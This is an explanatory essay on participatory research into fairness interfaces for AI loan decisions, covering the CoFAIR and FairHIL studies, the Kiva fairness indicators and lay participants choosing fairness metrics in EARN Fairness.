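4. **Broader evaluation.** People who were not in the workshops use the improved interface, either one at a time while thinking aloud or in large numbers online.

The first three stages fit into three workshops, though a team can combine research and design and hold two. The researchers need time between workshops to analyse what people said and build the next version, so even a small project can take several months.

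CoFAIR leaves out steps that two related methods include. In transparency design, researchers ask experts how a system works before they ask users, and then decide what users ought to understand. Because CoFAIR skips this step, its interfaces should suit the way users already think, but Stumpf and colleagues concede that the interfaces may also build in users' biases. In WeBuildAI, another participatory method, people help choose the features and the final model, whereas CoFAIR participants design an interface to a model that somebody else has built. A bank could follow every step of CoFAIR and end up with an excellent interface to a bad model, unless the interface also lets people change something.

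### Twelve applicants and four invented applications

The researchers recruited three participants in the United States, five in the United Kingdom and four in Japan through social media and personal contacts. Eight were women, and most had a bachelor's degree. All had applied for a loan, but they did not need to have been refused one. Each received £40 or the local equivalent. Each group met online for two two-hour sessions, three weeks apart. Native speakers ran the sessions in English and Japanese.

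Participants began the first workshop by discussing their own experiences of fair and unfair decisions, and what would make AI fair or unfair in hiring and medicine. The researchers then presented four fictitious loan applications, modelled on a well-known international bank's form, each with a decision supposedly made by an AI system. The applications differed between countries only in details such as names, dates and currency.

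The system approved Mark Benson, a homeowner with a very good credit score, for a small loan to buy a used car. It rejected Sadia Mohammed, who had a part-time job, a low income and a low credit score. It also rejected Jennifer Clary, whose details were very similar to Benson's, but accepted Kwame Odejima, whose application looked riskier. In Japan the four applicants were named Kazufumi Takahashi, Chihe Pak, Maika Suzuki and Dũng Nguyên.

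Only two of these four decisions follow ordinary lending logic. The researchers included Mohammed's application partly to see whether participants would suspect bias against minorities or age bias. Her case is the hardest to interpret because her finances alone could explain the refusal. The researchers included Clary because her finances could not explain her refusal.

For each application, the group discussed whether the decision was fair, why they thought so, and what else they would need to know to be sure. Most of the requirements came from the last question.

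### How Jennifer Clary's refusal became a comparison panel

Someone comparing Clary's form with Benson's could explain the different decisions in several ways. The model may use gender, or something that is not on the form. Both applicants may have been close to the pass mark, so that a trivial difference decided the outcome. Or the pair may be unusual, and hundreds of people like Clary may have got their loans.

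Nakao and colleagues report participants' requests across all four applications together, so readers can't tell exactly which ones Clary's case prompted. But the requests closely match these explanations. Participants worried that the model used gender or other protected features, or features nobody had told them about. They wanted to know how sure the algorithm was, or how close an application had come to the other result. They also asked how many similar applications had the same outcome and how many had a different one, and wanted to compare the details of those cases side by side.

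After the first workshop, two researchers analysed the recordings using thematic analysis, tagging remarks with codes and grouping the codes into themes. They then matched each kind of cue or request to a screen element and built clickable wireframes. The page for a single application began with the decision, the model's confidence and a short explanation of how the model worked. The details from the applicant's own form came next, with their weights, followed by details from outside organisations, such as the credit score and any driving offences. Buttons at the bottom led to a separate page of similar accepted or rejected cases.

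In the second workshop, the researchers went through the wireframes with participants screen by screen. They asked participants what helped them judge whether a decision was fair, what was missing, and what feedback they would want to give.

In the finished interface, similar cases no longer have their own page. They appear next to the selected application in a scatterplot, where each dot is another application. Higher dots are more similar to the selected application, and a dot's horizontal position shows the model's predicted likelihood of acceptance. Accepted applications are green and rejected ones yellow. If Clary and Benson were in the system and a user selected Clary, Benson would be a green dot near the top, on the far side of the 50% line. Clicking his dot would show the two applications feature by feature, with a similarity figure for each.

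The panel addresses participants' questions, but the researchers chose how to calculate similarity. They averaged it across all the features, so every feature counts equally. With the 26 features in their model, two people who match perfectly on all but one, and not at all on that one, are 96% similar, whether it is gender or credit score. If only gender separates Clary from Benson, she has evidence of discrimination, but if only credit score does, the bank has a defence. The feature-by-feature view would show her which it is, while the plot would put Benson at the same height in both cases. Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022) report in *Towards Responsible AI* that when loan officers and data scientists later saw a similar display, they liked comparing applications but did not understand how the similarity was calculated.

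The workshop material may also have created some of the demand for comparisons. Participants saw only four forms, and two were nearly identical but had opposite decisions, which probably encouraged them to compare. A real refused applicant has only her own form. The workshops are therefore good evidence that people use a comparison when they have one, but weaker evidence that they would miss one if they didn't. A bank that offered comparisons would also have to hide other customers' identities or invent typical customers.

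### From request to interface element

The comparison panel is one of several elements that Nakao and colleagues trace to requests or habits they saw in the workshops.

| What participants wanted or did | What the interface provides |
|---|---|
| Judged fairness by how many applications the system accepts | Counts of accepted and rejected applications, beside the number the user has marked fair or unfair |
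| Wanted to know everything the model uses, for fear of hidden features | A list of all 26 features and a plain-language explanation of the model |
| Wanted to know how important each feature is and how its values relate to decisions | A circle for each feature, sized by its weight, and a chart of accepted and rejected applications for each value |
| Wanted to know what helped or hurt a particular application | A bar for each feature, with stronger colour where it affected this decision more |
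| Wanted to know how sure the model was and how close the decision was | A percentage for each application |
| Did not understand the credit score or its role | A note on where each value came from, which appears when the user points at an icon |
| Wanted to compare similar applications, especially those with different outcomes | The scatterplot and the feature-by-feature comparison |
| Thought some cases need human judgement | A flag to mark an application for human review |
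| Wanted to change how much features count | Bars that the user can drag to change the weights |

The bars and the percentages come from a logistic regression, a common type of scoring model. It multiplies each of the applicant's values by that feature's weight and adds up the results, together with a constant, to get a total *z*. It then converts the total into a probability of acceptance:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

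A total of zero gives a probability of 50%, and the system accepts anything above that. Suppose Clary's total would be 0.2 if the model ignored gender. Her probability would be 55%, and she would get the loan. Now suppose the model has a gender feature, coded 1 for women and 0 for men, with a weight of −0.6. Her total falls to −0.4 and her probability to 40%, so the system rejects her. Benson's value for this feature is 0, so the weight doesn't change his total.

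The gender bar would be the same length for both of them, because length shows the weight. Its colour would be strong for Clary and faint for Benson, because colour shows the weight multiplied by the person's own value. The chart is compact because it combines a global and a local explanation, but a user who looks only at the length of the bars could easily conclude that gender hurt Benson too.

The percentage can also mislead, because the interface labels it as confidence when it is the probability of acceptance. A "confidence" of 3% on a rejected application means that the model estimated almost no chance of acceptance, but somebody seeing the screen for the first time might take it as low confidence in the rejection.

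Several elements provide less than participants wanted. One of the ideas of fairness that participants applied was equal treatment of groups, but the counts at the top of the screen cover all applications together. The charts for each feature separate the groups, but show percentages of all applications instead of approval rates. For the invented bank, which approved 60 of 100 citizens and 21 of 50 foreigners, the nationality chart would show 40% accepted and 27% rejected for citizens, and 14% accepted and 19% rejected for foreigners. A user can see that less than half of the foreigners' bar is green, but she has to do the division herself to learn that the approval rates are 60% and 42%.

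A British participant said, "I don't really know what a credit score of 921 is." The interface has a note on where the number comes from. This helps a person who suspects an error, but someone who wants to know whether 921 is good needs to see the scale.

Participants also placed great importance on procedural fairness, which they thought meant following a logical procedure and not using protected, incorrect or nonfactual information. One said that "unfair is being stereotyped" and gave the example of guessing a person's community from a postcode. A user can respond to this by dragging the postcode's weight down to zero. But there is no control for correcting a wrong postcode, although a wrong record is the error an applicant is most likely to be able to prove.

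The flag for human review came from discussions in which participants expected AI to reduce human bias but not to handle grey areas. One called AI "quite black and white" and thought that "you kind of need a person" to decide what is fair. In the prototype, the flag only marks a case. Participants in the 2019 international workshops who wanted a human involved often wanted someone with the power to make an exception, and whether a flag gives them that depends on what the bank does with it.

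### The eight principles of explanatory debugging

The researchers based the design on both the workshops and explanatory debugging, an approach in which a program shows users the reasons for its predictions and lets them correct those reasons. In this approach, a bug is a prediction that goes against what the user expects, rather than an error in the code. Nakao and colleagues extend the term to "fairness bugs", decisions that go against the user's sense of fairness.

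The approach comes from research on personal software. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) give the example of Alice, who wants her email program to file messages from her colleague Bob under sport if he mentions hockey and under work if he mentions their project. She could refile messages by hand for weeks until the program learns the difference. With explanatory debugging, she would see the words it uses to sort them and could add or remove some.

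In one experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had half an hour to improve a program that sorted messages into hockey and baseball, starting from only five examples of each. Forty of them could see and change the words behind the program's predictions, while the other 37 could only label messages by topic. The first group scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked, and each of their corrections improved the program about twice as much. Their programs finished with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.85, against 0.77 for the other group.

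When the researchers recalculated the results with programs that could use every word in the labelled messages, the people without explanations came out ahead, 0.94 to 0.87, because they had labelled 182 messages on average, compared with 47 for the people with explanations. Correcting a program's reasons helps when examples are scarce, as they are for a loan applicant with one refusal.

Alice decides what belongs in her sport folder, so her corrections are right by definition and affect nobody else. A loan scoring model, however, applies to every customer, and one applicant may want the credit score to count for less while another wants it to count for more. The email experiment does not show whose correction the lender should follow.

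Nakao and colleagues work with eight principles, of which four concern explanations and four concern the user's corrections.

| Principle | Meaning | In the loan prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Be iterative | Explain in short steps, as the user explores | Met: details and comparisons appear only when the user selects an application |
| Be sound | Do not describe the model as simpler than it is | Met: the bars show the model's actual weights |
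| Be complete | Leave out nothing that the model uses | Met: the interface lists every feature |
| Do not overwhelm | Keep to what people can take in | Attempted: panels stay hidden until needed, and the explanation of the model folds away |
| Be actionable | Let users make corrections on the explanation itself | Met: users drag the bars that explain the decision |
| Be reversible | Make corrections easy to undo | Partly met: users can cancel or overwrite their changes |
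| Honour feedback | Build corrections into the model | Not met |
| Show incremental changes | Let users see what each correction did | Not met |

The two unmet principles are those that would let users influence the model. Somebody who dragged the gender bar to zero on Clary's application would see only the bar move, because the model did not change. The researchers calculated the effect of the suggested weights offline, after the online study with 388 people. They acknowledge that this may have affected how people used the prototype and how well they judged fairness. Kulesza and colleagues cite research on thermostats that learn their owners' habits, in which people stopped giving feedback when it seemed to have no effect.

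The principle of reversibility is also weaker when people cannot see the effect of their changes. An undo button is useful because people can make a model worse by accident, but they have no reason to press it if they cannot see that they have done so.

With the control for changing weights, users suggested new weights for one application at a time, but a logistic regression has one set of weights for everybody. A user could remove gender from Clary's score and leave it in for the next woman on the list. It isn't obvious how the bank should interpret that, because the user may have meant that gender should never count, or only that Clary deserved the loan.

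To work on these problems, the researchers announced a year-long project in 2022 with Fujitsu, the company behind the earlier studies. The project would build users' feedback into the model and look for ways to keep out bad feedback (University of Glasgow, *Research project lends helping human hand to AI decisionmakers*, 2022). *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) reused parts of the loan interface in two studies. The interface for the first study ranked groups of applicants by acceptance rate, so users no longer had to calculate the rates themselves. It also displayed fairness metrics, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the earlier prototype so that people could form their own view from individual cases. In the second study, 66 people saw how their feedback changed the model's fairness while they were still working with it.

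### How much of the design came from the participants

The participants had most influence over what information the interface contains, while the researchers decided how it looks and works. Stumpf and colleagues say that they did not involve participants in detailed design, which is half of the second stage of their method. At this stage the loan applicants were closer to carefully interviewed clients than to equal partners of the designers.

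The one partial exception is the text explaining logistic regression, for which the researchers worked with participants to find wording that was simple and still true to the model.

The principles also predate the workshops. Simone Stumpf, who co-wrote both reports on the loan workshops, had already co-written the 2015 paper on explanatory debugging with three others. Nakao and colleagues justify nearly every panel by both a workshop request and a principle. Where the two agree, it is hard to know which one led to the panel. Participants would probably have asked for the list of features anyway, because the fear of hidden data is specific and unrelated to design theory. Nakao and colleagues cite no request for the buttons that mark a decision as fair or unfair, but these buttons supply feedback that the researchers needed.

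It is harder to tell whether participants came up with the weight control themselves or the workshop materials prompted it. Participants did want to change how much features count, but the wireframes in the second workshop already displayed weights, and the researchers asked what feedback people would like to give to fix unfair decisions. A person who sees a bar labelled "weight" and is asked that question will quite naturally say she would change the weight. The request is much stronger evidence if participants raised it in the first workshop, when they had only the application forms in front of them, but the paper doesn't report when they raised it.

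The landlords in the Amsterdam interviews mostly had little use for feature weights and wanted to know which rule they had broken. Part of the reason must be that the model there only raises a suspicion, and any penalty would be for a broken rule. In lending, the score is the reason for the refusal, so the weights come much closer to explaining it.

The role that people played matters too. The landlords imagined receiving a letter about their own home. The loan participants had all applied for loans themselves, but they judged decisions about other people, and the interface they helped to shape lets its user inspect a whole list of applications, as an auditor would. A refused customer might want only one or two of the panels, probably the bars for her own application and the comparison with someone who got the loan. The workshops show what people want when they check a system for fairness,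 so a bank writing a refusal letter would need to ask again what refused customers want.

At least one of the requests also came up in another study. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people without AI training what fairness meant to them in a credit-rating system. Fifteen began by going through the features the model used, and half thought it should not use certain features at all. Several of the researchers had also worked on the earlier loan studies, but the participants were new.

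Nakao and colleagues looked for cultural differences between the three countries in the information people wanted and found none that affected the overall design. In Fujitsu's *“Fairness by Design”, Heralding New Horizons for AI technologies* (2021), an interview with three of the company's researchers, Yuri Nakao does describe a difference in what fairness meant to participants. In the American and British workshops, Nakao says, it typically meant equal treatment regardless of gender or race, while in Japan it meant equal treatment regardless of position, skills or financial status.

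Both statements can be true, because people with different ideas of fairness may want to see the same list of features and then object to different items on it. But the Japanese participants' idea of fairness, if Nakao describes it correctly, is awkward for any scoring model, because lenders look mostly at financial status. Dragging a few bars would not satisfy somebody who thinks that income should not count. Only four people took part in Japan, so more workshops there would be needed to support a finding about the country.

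### What the online sessions prevented

Stumpf and colleagues had planned to meet participants in person, but the pandemic stopped them. They say they would otherwise have held three longer workshops instead of two two-hour sessions. They would also have brought people into one room, because they found online discussions very difficult to lead, and involved participants much more in the design itself through sketching and paper prototyping, which is very hard to do on a video call.

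Whether participants could rearrange the design themselves matters most for deciding whose design it was. The Scandinavian typographers of the 1980s could pick up a piece of plywood and move it, while the loan applicants could only comment on a wireframe that the researchers had already arranged. If the applicants had been able to change the wireframe, they might have put Clary and Benson side by side on the first screen or removed the scatterplot.

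Meeting in person would probably not have been enough, since the researchers report that many participants are too timid to sketch. Having someone on hand to turn a rough idea into something that works seems to help. In the 2026 credit-rating study, held in person with one participant at a time, people who could not express a fairness rule in the software explained it aloud or drew it on paper. Its researchers helped them make the rule precise, checked it with them, and wrote the code on the spot. Each session took about an hour and a half, so a project with 12 participants could have fit in an extra workshop of this kind.

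## The same questions put to professionals

In autumn 2020, the team that ran the loan applicants' workshops held a second round with six loan officers and six data scientists from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Bank staff know things about lending that applicants do not, since loan officers have turned people down in person and data scientists know how the scoring model was developed.

### A thousand real loans and a causal graph

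The loan officers and data scientists met separately, as Stumpf and colleagues advise for people with different tasks. Each group had two two-hour online sessions, in September and November. Five of the loan officers had granted loans in branches across Italy, and four of the data scientists worked closely on AI fairness.

The public had discussed four invented applications, whereas Nakao and colleagues gave the professionals anonymised records of 1,000 real ones, each with 26 features and the decision. Participants received the file in advance and spent an hour of the first session examining it however they liked, while the researchers drew charts on the spot to answer their questions.

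The researchers then introduced a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one feature to another means that the first influences the second. If arrows run from citizenship to income, from income to the credit risk rating, and from the rating to the decision, then citizenship affects who gets a loan even though no arrow joins it to the decision directly. A table of approval rates would show the gap between citizens and foreigners, but not how it arises. One data scientist noted that if gender affects the decision through the risk rating, the bank has to decide whether to accept that. A loan officer asked whether they could remove gender from the graph.

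An algorithm had worked out the arrows from the data. It can be wrong about what causes what, so Nakao and colleagues suggest asking people who know the field to check the result.

### What loan officers and data scientists wanted

Loan officers mostly judged fairness one application at a time and looked first at whether the person could afford the loan. One asked why someone who can afford a loan should get a different answer for a car than for healthcare. Another, who had spent two years in a small-town branch, thought an employee's knowledge of the customer could help the system reach the right decision. Relying on that knowledge risks favouritism, as bank managers' personal judgement did.

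Data scientists preferred to compare groups because they could do so objectively. "How do we assess that two people are similar?" one asked. The data scientists wanted people to check the model before the bank adopted it, whereas loan officers wanted a person involved in the decisions themselves.

Both groups thought an AI system should not use gender or citizenship. Age was harder to decide, since young people have had no time to build up a credit history and a long repayment period is riskier with an older borrower.

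Knowledge of lending can also make a gap in rejection rates look normal. One loan officer noticed that the bank rejected foreigners more often and called the difference "not so small". Another saw nothing unusual in the figures, because citizens usually earn more, but that difference in income may be the disadvantage a foreign applicant is complaining about.

Nakao and colleagues turned the discussions into 37 requirements and recorded whether data scientists, loan officers or both had asked for each. Both groups asked for 25. The ten that came only from data scientists mostly concern the data and the model, such as filling in missing values, finding out where a value came from and optimising the model automatically. Only loan officers wanted to see how a decision would change if an applicant's details were different. They were also the only group to ask for a way to tell data scientists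 that a feature was questionable, presumably because they cannot change the model themselves.

### FairHIL and the tests with 17 staff

The resulting interface, FairHIL (HIL stands for "human in the loop"), has seven components. Users first mark the features they consider sensitive and choose how to measure fairness. Data scientists can pick from five metrics, while loan officers get only the statistical parity difference, which is one group's approval rate minus another's. Both kinds of user can also build their own measure from the features.

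The main screen shows a causal graph with the approval rates for each feature inside it. Other panels give details of a selected feature, approval rates for combinations such as young foreign women, the raw data, and a plot for comparing applications. Users can switch between the decisions in the dataset and the model's predictions to check whether a gap predates the model. They can mark a feature as unfair but cannot remove it or change its weight, although both groups had asked for that. Nakao and colleagues had excluded changes to the model from the project.

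They then tested FairHIL with eight loan officers and nine data scientists from the same bank, in individual one-hour online sessions. Participants thought aloud as they used it.

| Component | Loan officers who would use it (of 8) | Data scientists who would use it (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates for combinations of features | 7 | 9 |
| Comparison of applications | 6 | 9 |
| Builder for one's own measure | 4 | 7 |

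Data scientists wanted the builder for metrics that FairHIL lacked. Loan officers wanted to define affordability and accept anyone who could afford the loan, whatever their other features. This rule would treat people with the same finances alike but keep any gap in approval rates that comes from unequal incomes.

Five of the eight loan officers had difficulty with the term "target", the outcome that the model predicts, and four with "sensitive feature". They often took both to mean anything that matters to the decision. A loan officer who marks income as sensitive for that reason would make the software check for discrimination against people with low incomes.

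The fairness metrics did not convince the experts either. Data scientists in particular wanted to know how to calculate, choose and apply them. One said that the five metrics offered would not help in understanding "if I am being discriminatory". If metrics do not convince people who build models, a metric on a bank's refusal letter is unlikely to reassure a customer.

The tests show what staff liked, but not whether they would catch an unfair model. Nakao and colleagues chose not to measure task success because they consider fairness too subjective. One loan officer said the graph confirmed a belief from experience that age matters more than gender or citizenship. The officer may have read the data correctly, or may have found what they expected.

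### Did the people differ, or the materials?

The professionals' list overlaps with what Nakao and colleagues had heard from loan applicants. A "no" in this table means the researchers report no such request.

| Request | Applicants | Loan officers | Data scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the features and how much each counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| See how close a decision was | Yes | Yes | Yes |
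| Compare similar applications | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change the feature weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Know where a value such as the credit score came from | Yes | No | Yes |
| Send unclear cases to a person | Yes | No | No |
| Try out different details for an applicant | No | Yes | No |
| See how much data is missing | No | Yes | Yes |
| See fairness metrics | No | Yes | Yes |
| Know who made the model | No | Yes | Yes |

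The two groups saw different materials, so their different requirements don't establish that applicants care about their own case and professionals about the whole system. The public saw four completed forms, which gave them little reason to ask how much data was missing. The professionals' list includes four requirements about causal graphs, which the researchers had shown only to them. Similarly, the applicants' two near-identical forms may have prompted their requests for comparisons.

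Loan officers and data scientists do very different jobs, yet they agreed on about two thirds of the list after working with the same file. Nakao and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that one interface might suit both. The twelve participants shared an employer, which may explain some of the agreement, but people might also ask for whatever the material in front of them brings to mind. The data scientists' behaviour in the tests supports this second explanation. In the workshops they had shown little interest in individual cases, but once they could try the raw data, all nine liked having it and said they would compare applications.

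The researchers could have separated the two effects by giving some applicants the dataset and some staff the four forms. Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, came closer to this. They studied a system that suggests candidates to recruiters at Jobindex, which runs Denmark's largest job portal, and used largely the same interview guide for everyone. Participants first said what fairness in hiring meant to them, and only then heard the researchers' definition and discussed at least two invented cases. This design makes differences between groups easier to interpret. However, 26 of the 40 participants worked for Jobindex, as Kaya does, five represented companies that hire, and only nine were job seekers. A simple count of opinions would mostly reflect Jobindex's view, although Kaya and Bogers stress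 that the possible harm to job seekers, such as losing a job through discrimination, is severe.

### Kiva staff speaking for borrowers

Kiva is an American nonprofit whose website lets people lend small sums, usually $25, to borrowers around the world. By early 2026 it had lent $2.4 billion to six million borrowers in 79 countries. Local organisations help borrowers apply, and lenders choose whom to fund. Kiva influences that choice through its search results and recommendations, so a borrower can go unfunded because few lenders saw her request.

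In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026), nine Kiva employees from five departments worked out how the organisation could monitor whether this system is fair. The researchers held three workshops between December 2024 and June 2025, each with two to four people and two one-hour sessions on Zoom. Participants designed search results for a new lender in the first session and personalised emails to existing lenders in the second. In each session, they listed what matters for fairness, chose the three most important factors and discussed who would gain or lose from putting those first.

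The researchers used organisational justice theory to interpret the discussions. The theory was first used to study how employers treat employees, and it distinguishes procedural and interactional justice from distributive justice, or outcome fairness.

Much of the discussion concerned respect. Photographs help lenders see a borrower as a person, but one employee pointed out that a clear photo of a smiling face probably attracts more money, which is unfair to everyone else. On procedure, employees disagreed about how far Kiva should be "playing God" by promoting the loans it thinks deserve help. One proposed copying farmers' markets, where sellers change stalls so that everybody gets a good place at some point. Another wanted lenders to decide whether Kiva chose for them. Outcomes were the hardest to judge. One employee was not sure whether fairness meant that loans posted on the same day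 should fill up at the same speed.

| Kind of justice | What Kiva could track |
|---|---|
| Interactional | Borrowers' age, gender and other characteristics; the emotion a photo conveys; how much information lenders get, and how good it is |
| Procedural | Time remaining, category and size of loans; share of users who search and share who rely on recommendations; what users think of the algorithms |
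| Distributive | Risk to the lender against benefit to the borrower; feedback on whether people find the outcomes fair |

A developer could calculate the share of users who search straight away, but "quality of information" is not yet a requirement because somebody still has to define what counts as good. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues give no formulas or thresholds. They plan a dashboard to give staff from different departments a common basis for debate, which is a reasonable use for loosely defined indicators. Each group agreed on three indicators, but nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others.

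No borrowers or lenders took part. The researchers had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and working with borrowers in dozens of countries would have raised problems of language, logistics and ethics.

Asking staff has advantages. They had been with Kiva for five and a half years on average, and they see conflicts that a single borrower cannot, such as one loan moving down the page when another is promoted. They also decide what Kiva changes, so their proposals have a good chance of being adopted.

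The drawback is that only people who also have to keep Kiva running represent borrowers' interests in the discussion. The most popular indicators were the funding rates of loans that were about to expire or nearly funded, and lender conversion, which measures how many lenders keep coming back. One employee argued that returning lenders ultimately help borrowers, because more money means more loans. This may be true of borrowers in general, but it doesn't help a borrower whose own loan expires. Similarly, the indicators for respectful treatment record what lenders see of a borrower, not whether the borrower likes how their photo and story present them.

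Employees also tend to favour the group they work with most. The researchers tried to balance this by mixing departments, but could not always schedule the mix they wanted.

An earlier study, *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (Sonboli, Smith and colleagues, 2021), asked users instead of staff what helpful explanations might look like on Kiva if its recommendations took fairness into account. But lenders are the ones who would use such recommendations, so borrowers still had no say. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues suggest reaching borrowers through local organisations or letting them contribute remotely in their own time, but warn that such feedback can favour whoever is most vocal or has time to respond.

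### Can one group's list serve another?

At least one team has used professionals' requirements to design for the public. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) built a tool that helps people without AI training choose fairness metrics for credit ratings. They took their requirements from the loan officers' list because they believed that loan officers, who also know little about AI, were closer to lay people than data scientists were.

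Luo and colleagues kept 20 of the 27 requirements that loan officers had raised, alone or together with data scientists, and added one. They left out the causal graph and the ability to change weights, remove features and report questionable ones. The loan officers had never listed the origin of each value. The resulting list was meant for decision subjects, but it lacked the source of the credit score and control over the weights, both of which loan applicants had asked for. Nakao and Stumpf had also worked on the applicants' workshops, so the team could have started from the applicants' requests.

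Putting the questions to loan officers instead of applicants worked for much of the list, since both groups wanted to see the features, close decisions and similar cases. Loan officers' answers are also a sensible guide to which technical terms need explaining. But loan officers know lending and applicants usually do not, so loan officers have little reason to ask what a credit score means, as applicants did. They also don't need a button that sends a case to a person, because they are the people who would receive it.

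Professionals can think of things that applicants miss. Only loan officers asked to see what would happen if an applicant's details changed, which is probably the most useful function for someone who wants to be accepted next time. So a bank could start with its staff's list of requests. Before it builds anything, though, it should show the list to people it has refused, along with their own refusal letters, and ask them what is missing.

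## Sessions in which lay participants set the fairness criteria

A bank that wants to show a refused applicant evidence of fairness has to decide which features to check, which metric to apply and how large a gap to tolerate. AI experts usually make these choices. In three studies published in 2025 and 2026, researchers from the University of Glasgow and Fujitsu instead asked lay participants to make them, as people who might one day be subject to a credit decision.

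All three studies used the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features and labels each as good or bad credit. They also used the same logistic regression, which the researchers trained on this dataset and which correctly labeled 76% of applicants in a test set. The researchers explained the same eight fairness metrics to participants in each study.

### The eight metrics

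Equal opportunity is already familiar, and demographic parity is another name for the statistical parity difference, which is one group's approval rate minus another's. In the notation for the other metrics, Ŷ = 1 means that the model approves an applicant, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, and G is the applicant's group. For example, P(Ŷ = 1 | G = foreign) is the approval rate among foreigners.

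- Conditional statistical parity compares approval rates among people who share a legitimate characteristic *l*, such as a steady job: P(Ŷ = 1 | L = *l*, G = citizen) − P(Ŷ = 1 | L = *l*, G = foreign).
- Predictive equality compares how often the model approves people who would not repay: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = citizen) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = foreign).
- Counterfactual fairness is the share of applicants who would get the same decision if one feature, such as gender, had a different value: (1/N) Σ 1{f(x, a) = f(x, a′)}. Here f is the model, a the real value, a′ the changed one and x everything else, and 1{…} equals 1 when the two decisions match.
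- Consistency measures how well people's decisions match those of the five applicants most like them: 1 − (1/N) Σ |ŷᵢ − mᵢ|. Here ŷᵢ is 1 or 0 for person *i*, and mᵢ is the share of the five similar applicants whom the model approves.

Equalised odds is the larger of the equal opportunity gap and the predictive equality gap. The outcome test compares the share of successful applicants in each group who would repay.

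These can diverge widely. Suppose that, at the invented bank with 100 citizens and 50 foreigners, 80 of the citizens and 20 of the foreigners have steady jobs.

| Metric | Citizens | Foreigners | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 60 of 100 (60%) | 21 of 50 (42%) | 18 |
| Equal opportunity | 56 of 70 (80%) | 20 of 25 (80%) | 0 |
| Predictive equality | 4 of 30 (13%) | 1 of 25 (4%) | 9 |
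| Outcome test | 56 of 60 (93%) | 20 of 21 (95%) | 2 |
| Conditional statistical parity, steady job | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 0 |
| Conditional statistical parity, no steady job | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7 of 30 (23%) | 3 |

Most of the 18-point gap disappears under conditional statistical parity because fewer of the foreigners have steady jobs. This is a good defence for the bank if foreigners prefer temporary work, but a poor one if employers won't hire them for steady jobs.

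Counterfactual fairness counts only decisions that change. It includes Jennifer Clary, who lost her loan because of the gender weight in the earlier example, but not a woman whose probability of acceptance falls from 90% to 83%, because she gets the loan either way.

The researchers also used a simplified version of counterfactual fairness, which changes one feature, such as gender, and keeps everything else the same. The original metric, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, also changes whatever that feature influences, such as a woman's employment record. Under the simplified version, any model that leaves gender out scores 100%, even if it penalises part-time work and most part-time workers are women.

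### Choosing alone in EARN Fairness

EARN stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate. Luo and colleagues had 18 people aged 18 to 47 complete the first two steps individually, in one-hour sessions, and the last two in teams.

In the individual session, each participant watched a video tutorial and then explored the metrics in the researchers' tool. The tool showed every test applicant as a small picture, green for good credit and red for bad, and sorted the pictures into the groups that a metric compares. Participants who were puzzled by a percentage could count the people behind it. They then ranked their top three metrics, set thresholds and explained their reasons.

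Seven participants ranked conditional statistical parity first, six counterfactual fairness, five consistency, one equal opportunity and one equalised odds. The total is 20 because two people each ranked two metrics equal first. Nobody ranked demographic parity first, although fairness researchers use it more than any other metric, and only two people ranked it third.

Five participants objected that demographic parity ignores people's qualifications. Those who liked conditional statistical parity wanted to compare people in similar circumstances. One, a manager, thought that comparing people with different jobs would itself be a kind of discrimination. Another pointed out that, as the steady-job example shows, age can affect someone's credit history and employment, so grouping people by those features can hide the effect of age.

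Consistency appealed to people because it resembles how they already judge fairness. One participant said comparing herself with others would help her see why she had not done better, much like the comparisons loan applicants asked for in their design workshops. But five people doubted that anyone could define similarity objectively.

Most participants also wanted to apply the group metrics to groups defined by combinations of features, such as young women, but four preferred to look at one feature at a time.

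On average, participants would accept a gap of 9.28 percentage points between two groups, with individual answers from 0 to 30. For combinations of features the average was 13 points, and for the two individual fairness metrics they wanted a score of at least 92.44%. Luo and colleagues call these thresholds relatively strict compared with the law and common practice, but for groups this is only partly true. The average is just below the usual 10-point convention, and the legal convention is a ratio of 0.8, so whether a 9.28-point gap meets it depends on the approval rates. If a bank approves 60% of citizens, that gap means it approves 50.7% of foreigners, a ratio of 0.85, which meets the legal convention. If it approves 20% of citizens, it approves 10.7% of foreigners, and the ratio of 0.54 falls well short.

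Four people said they were more lenient about combinations of features because more features should allow more leeway. There is also a statistical reason for leniency. Combinations contain fewer people, and the tool reported the largest gap between any two of them, so chance alone produces bigger gaps.

### How three teams reached agreement

Luo and colleagues split people with similar rankings across three teams of six, so that every team would have something to negotiate. One member of the third team missed the session. Each team had to agree unanimously on a metric or a combination of metrics, and the researchers did not intervene. They had a voting method ready in case of deadlock but did not need it.

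The first team narrowed its options by voting. It chose combinations of features over single ones, dropped the three least popular metrics, and then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. Members argued about the merits of the metrics only after this tie. One objected that group metrics would give a loan to only one of two people with the same income because of her group. Another replied that he would choose individual fairness only if he were selfish. They settled on conditional statistical parity as the main test, with counterfactual fairness as a second check when someone complains.

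In the second team, each member used the tool to defend their own top three, and nobody changed their mind. A vote failed too, because the team accepted only unanimous decisions. One member then proposed checking conditional statistical parity first and individual fairness within the resulting groups. Five of the six wanted counterfactual fairness for the second step, and the sixth wanted consistency as well, so the team included both.

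Two members dominated the third team's debate. One argued for comparing people with similar jobs and finances, and the other for first removing any influence of age, gender and foreign worker status. The team sided with the second member and ranked counterfactual fairness first, followed by conditional statistical parity. It also agreed that the group comparison must cover at least age and gender.

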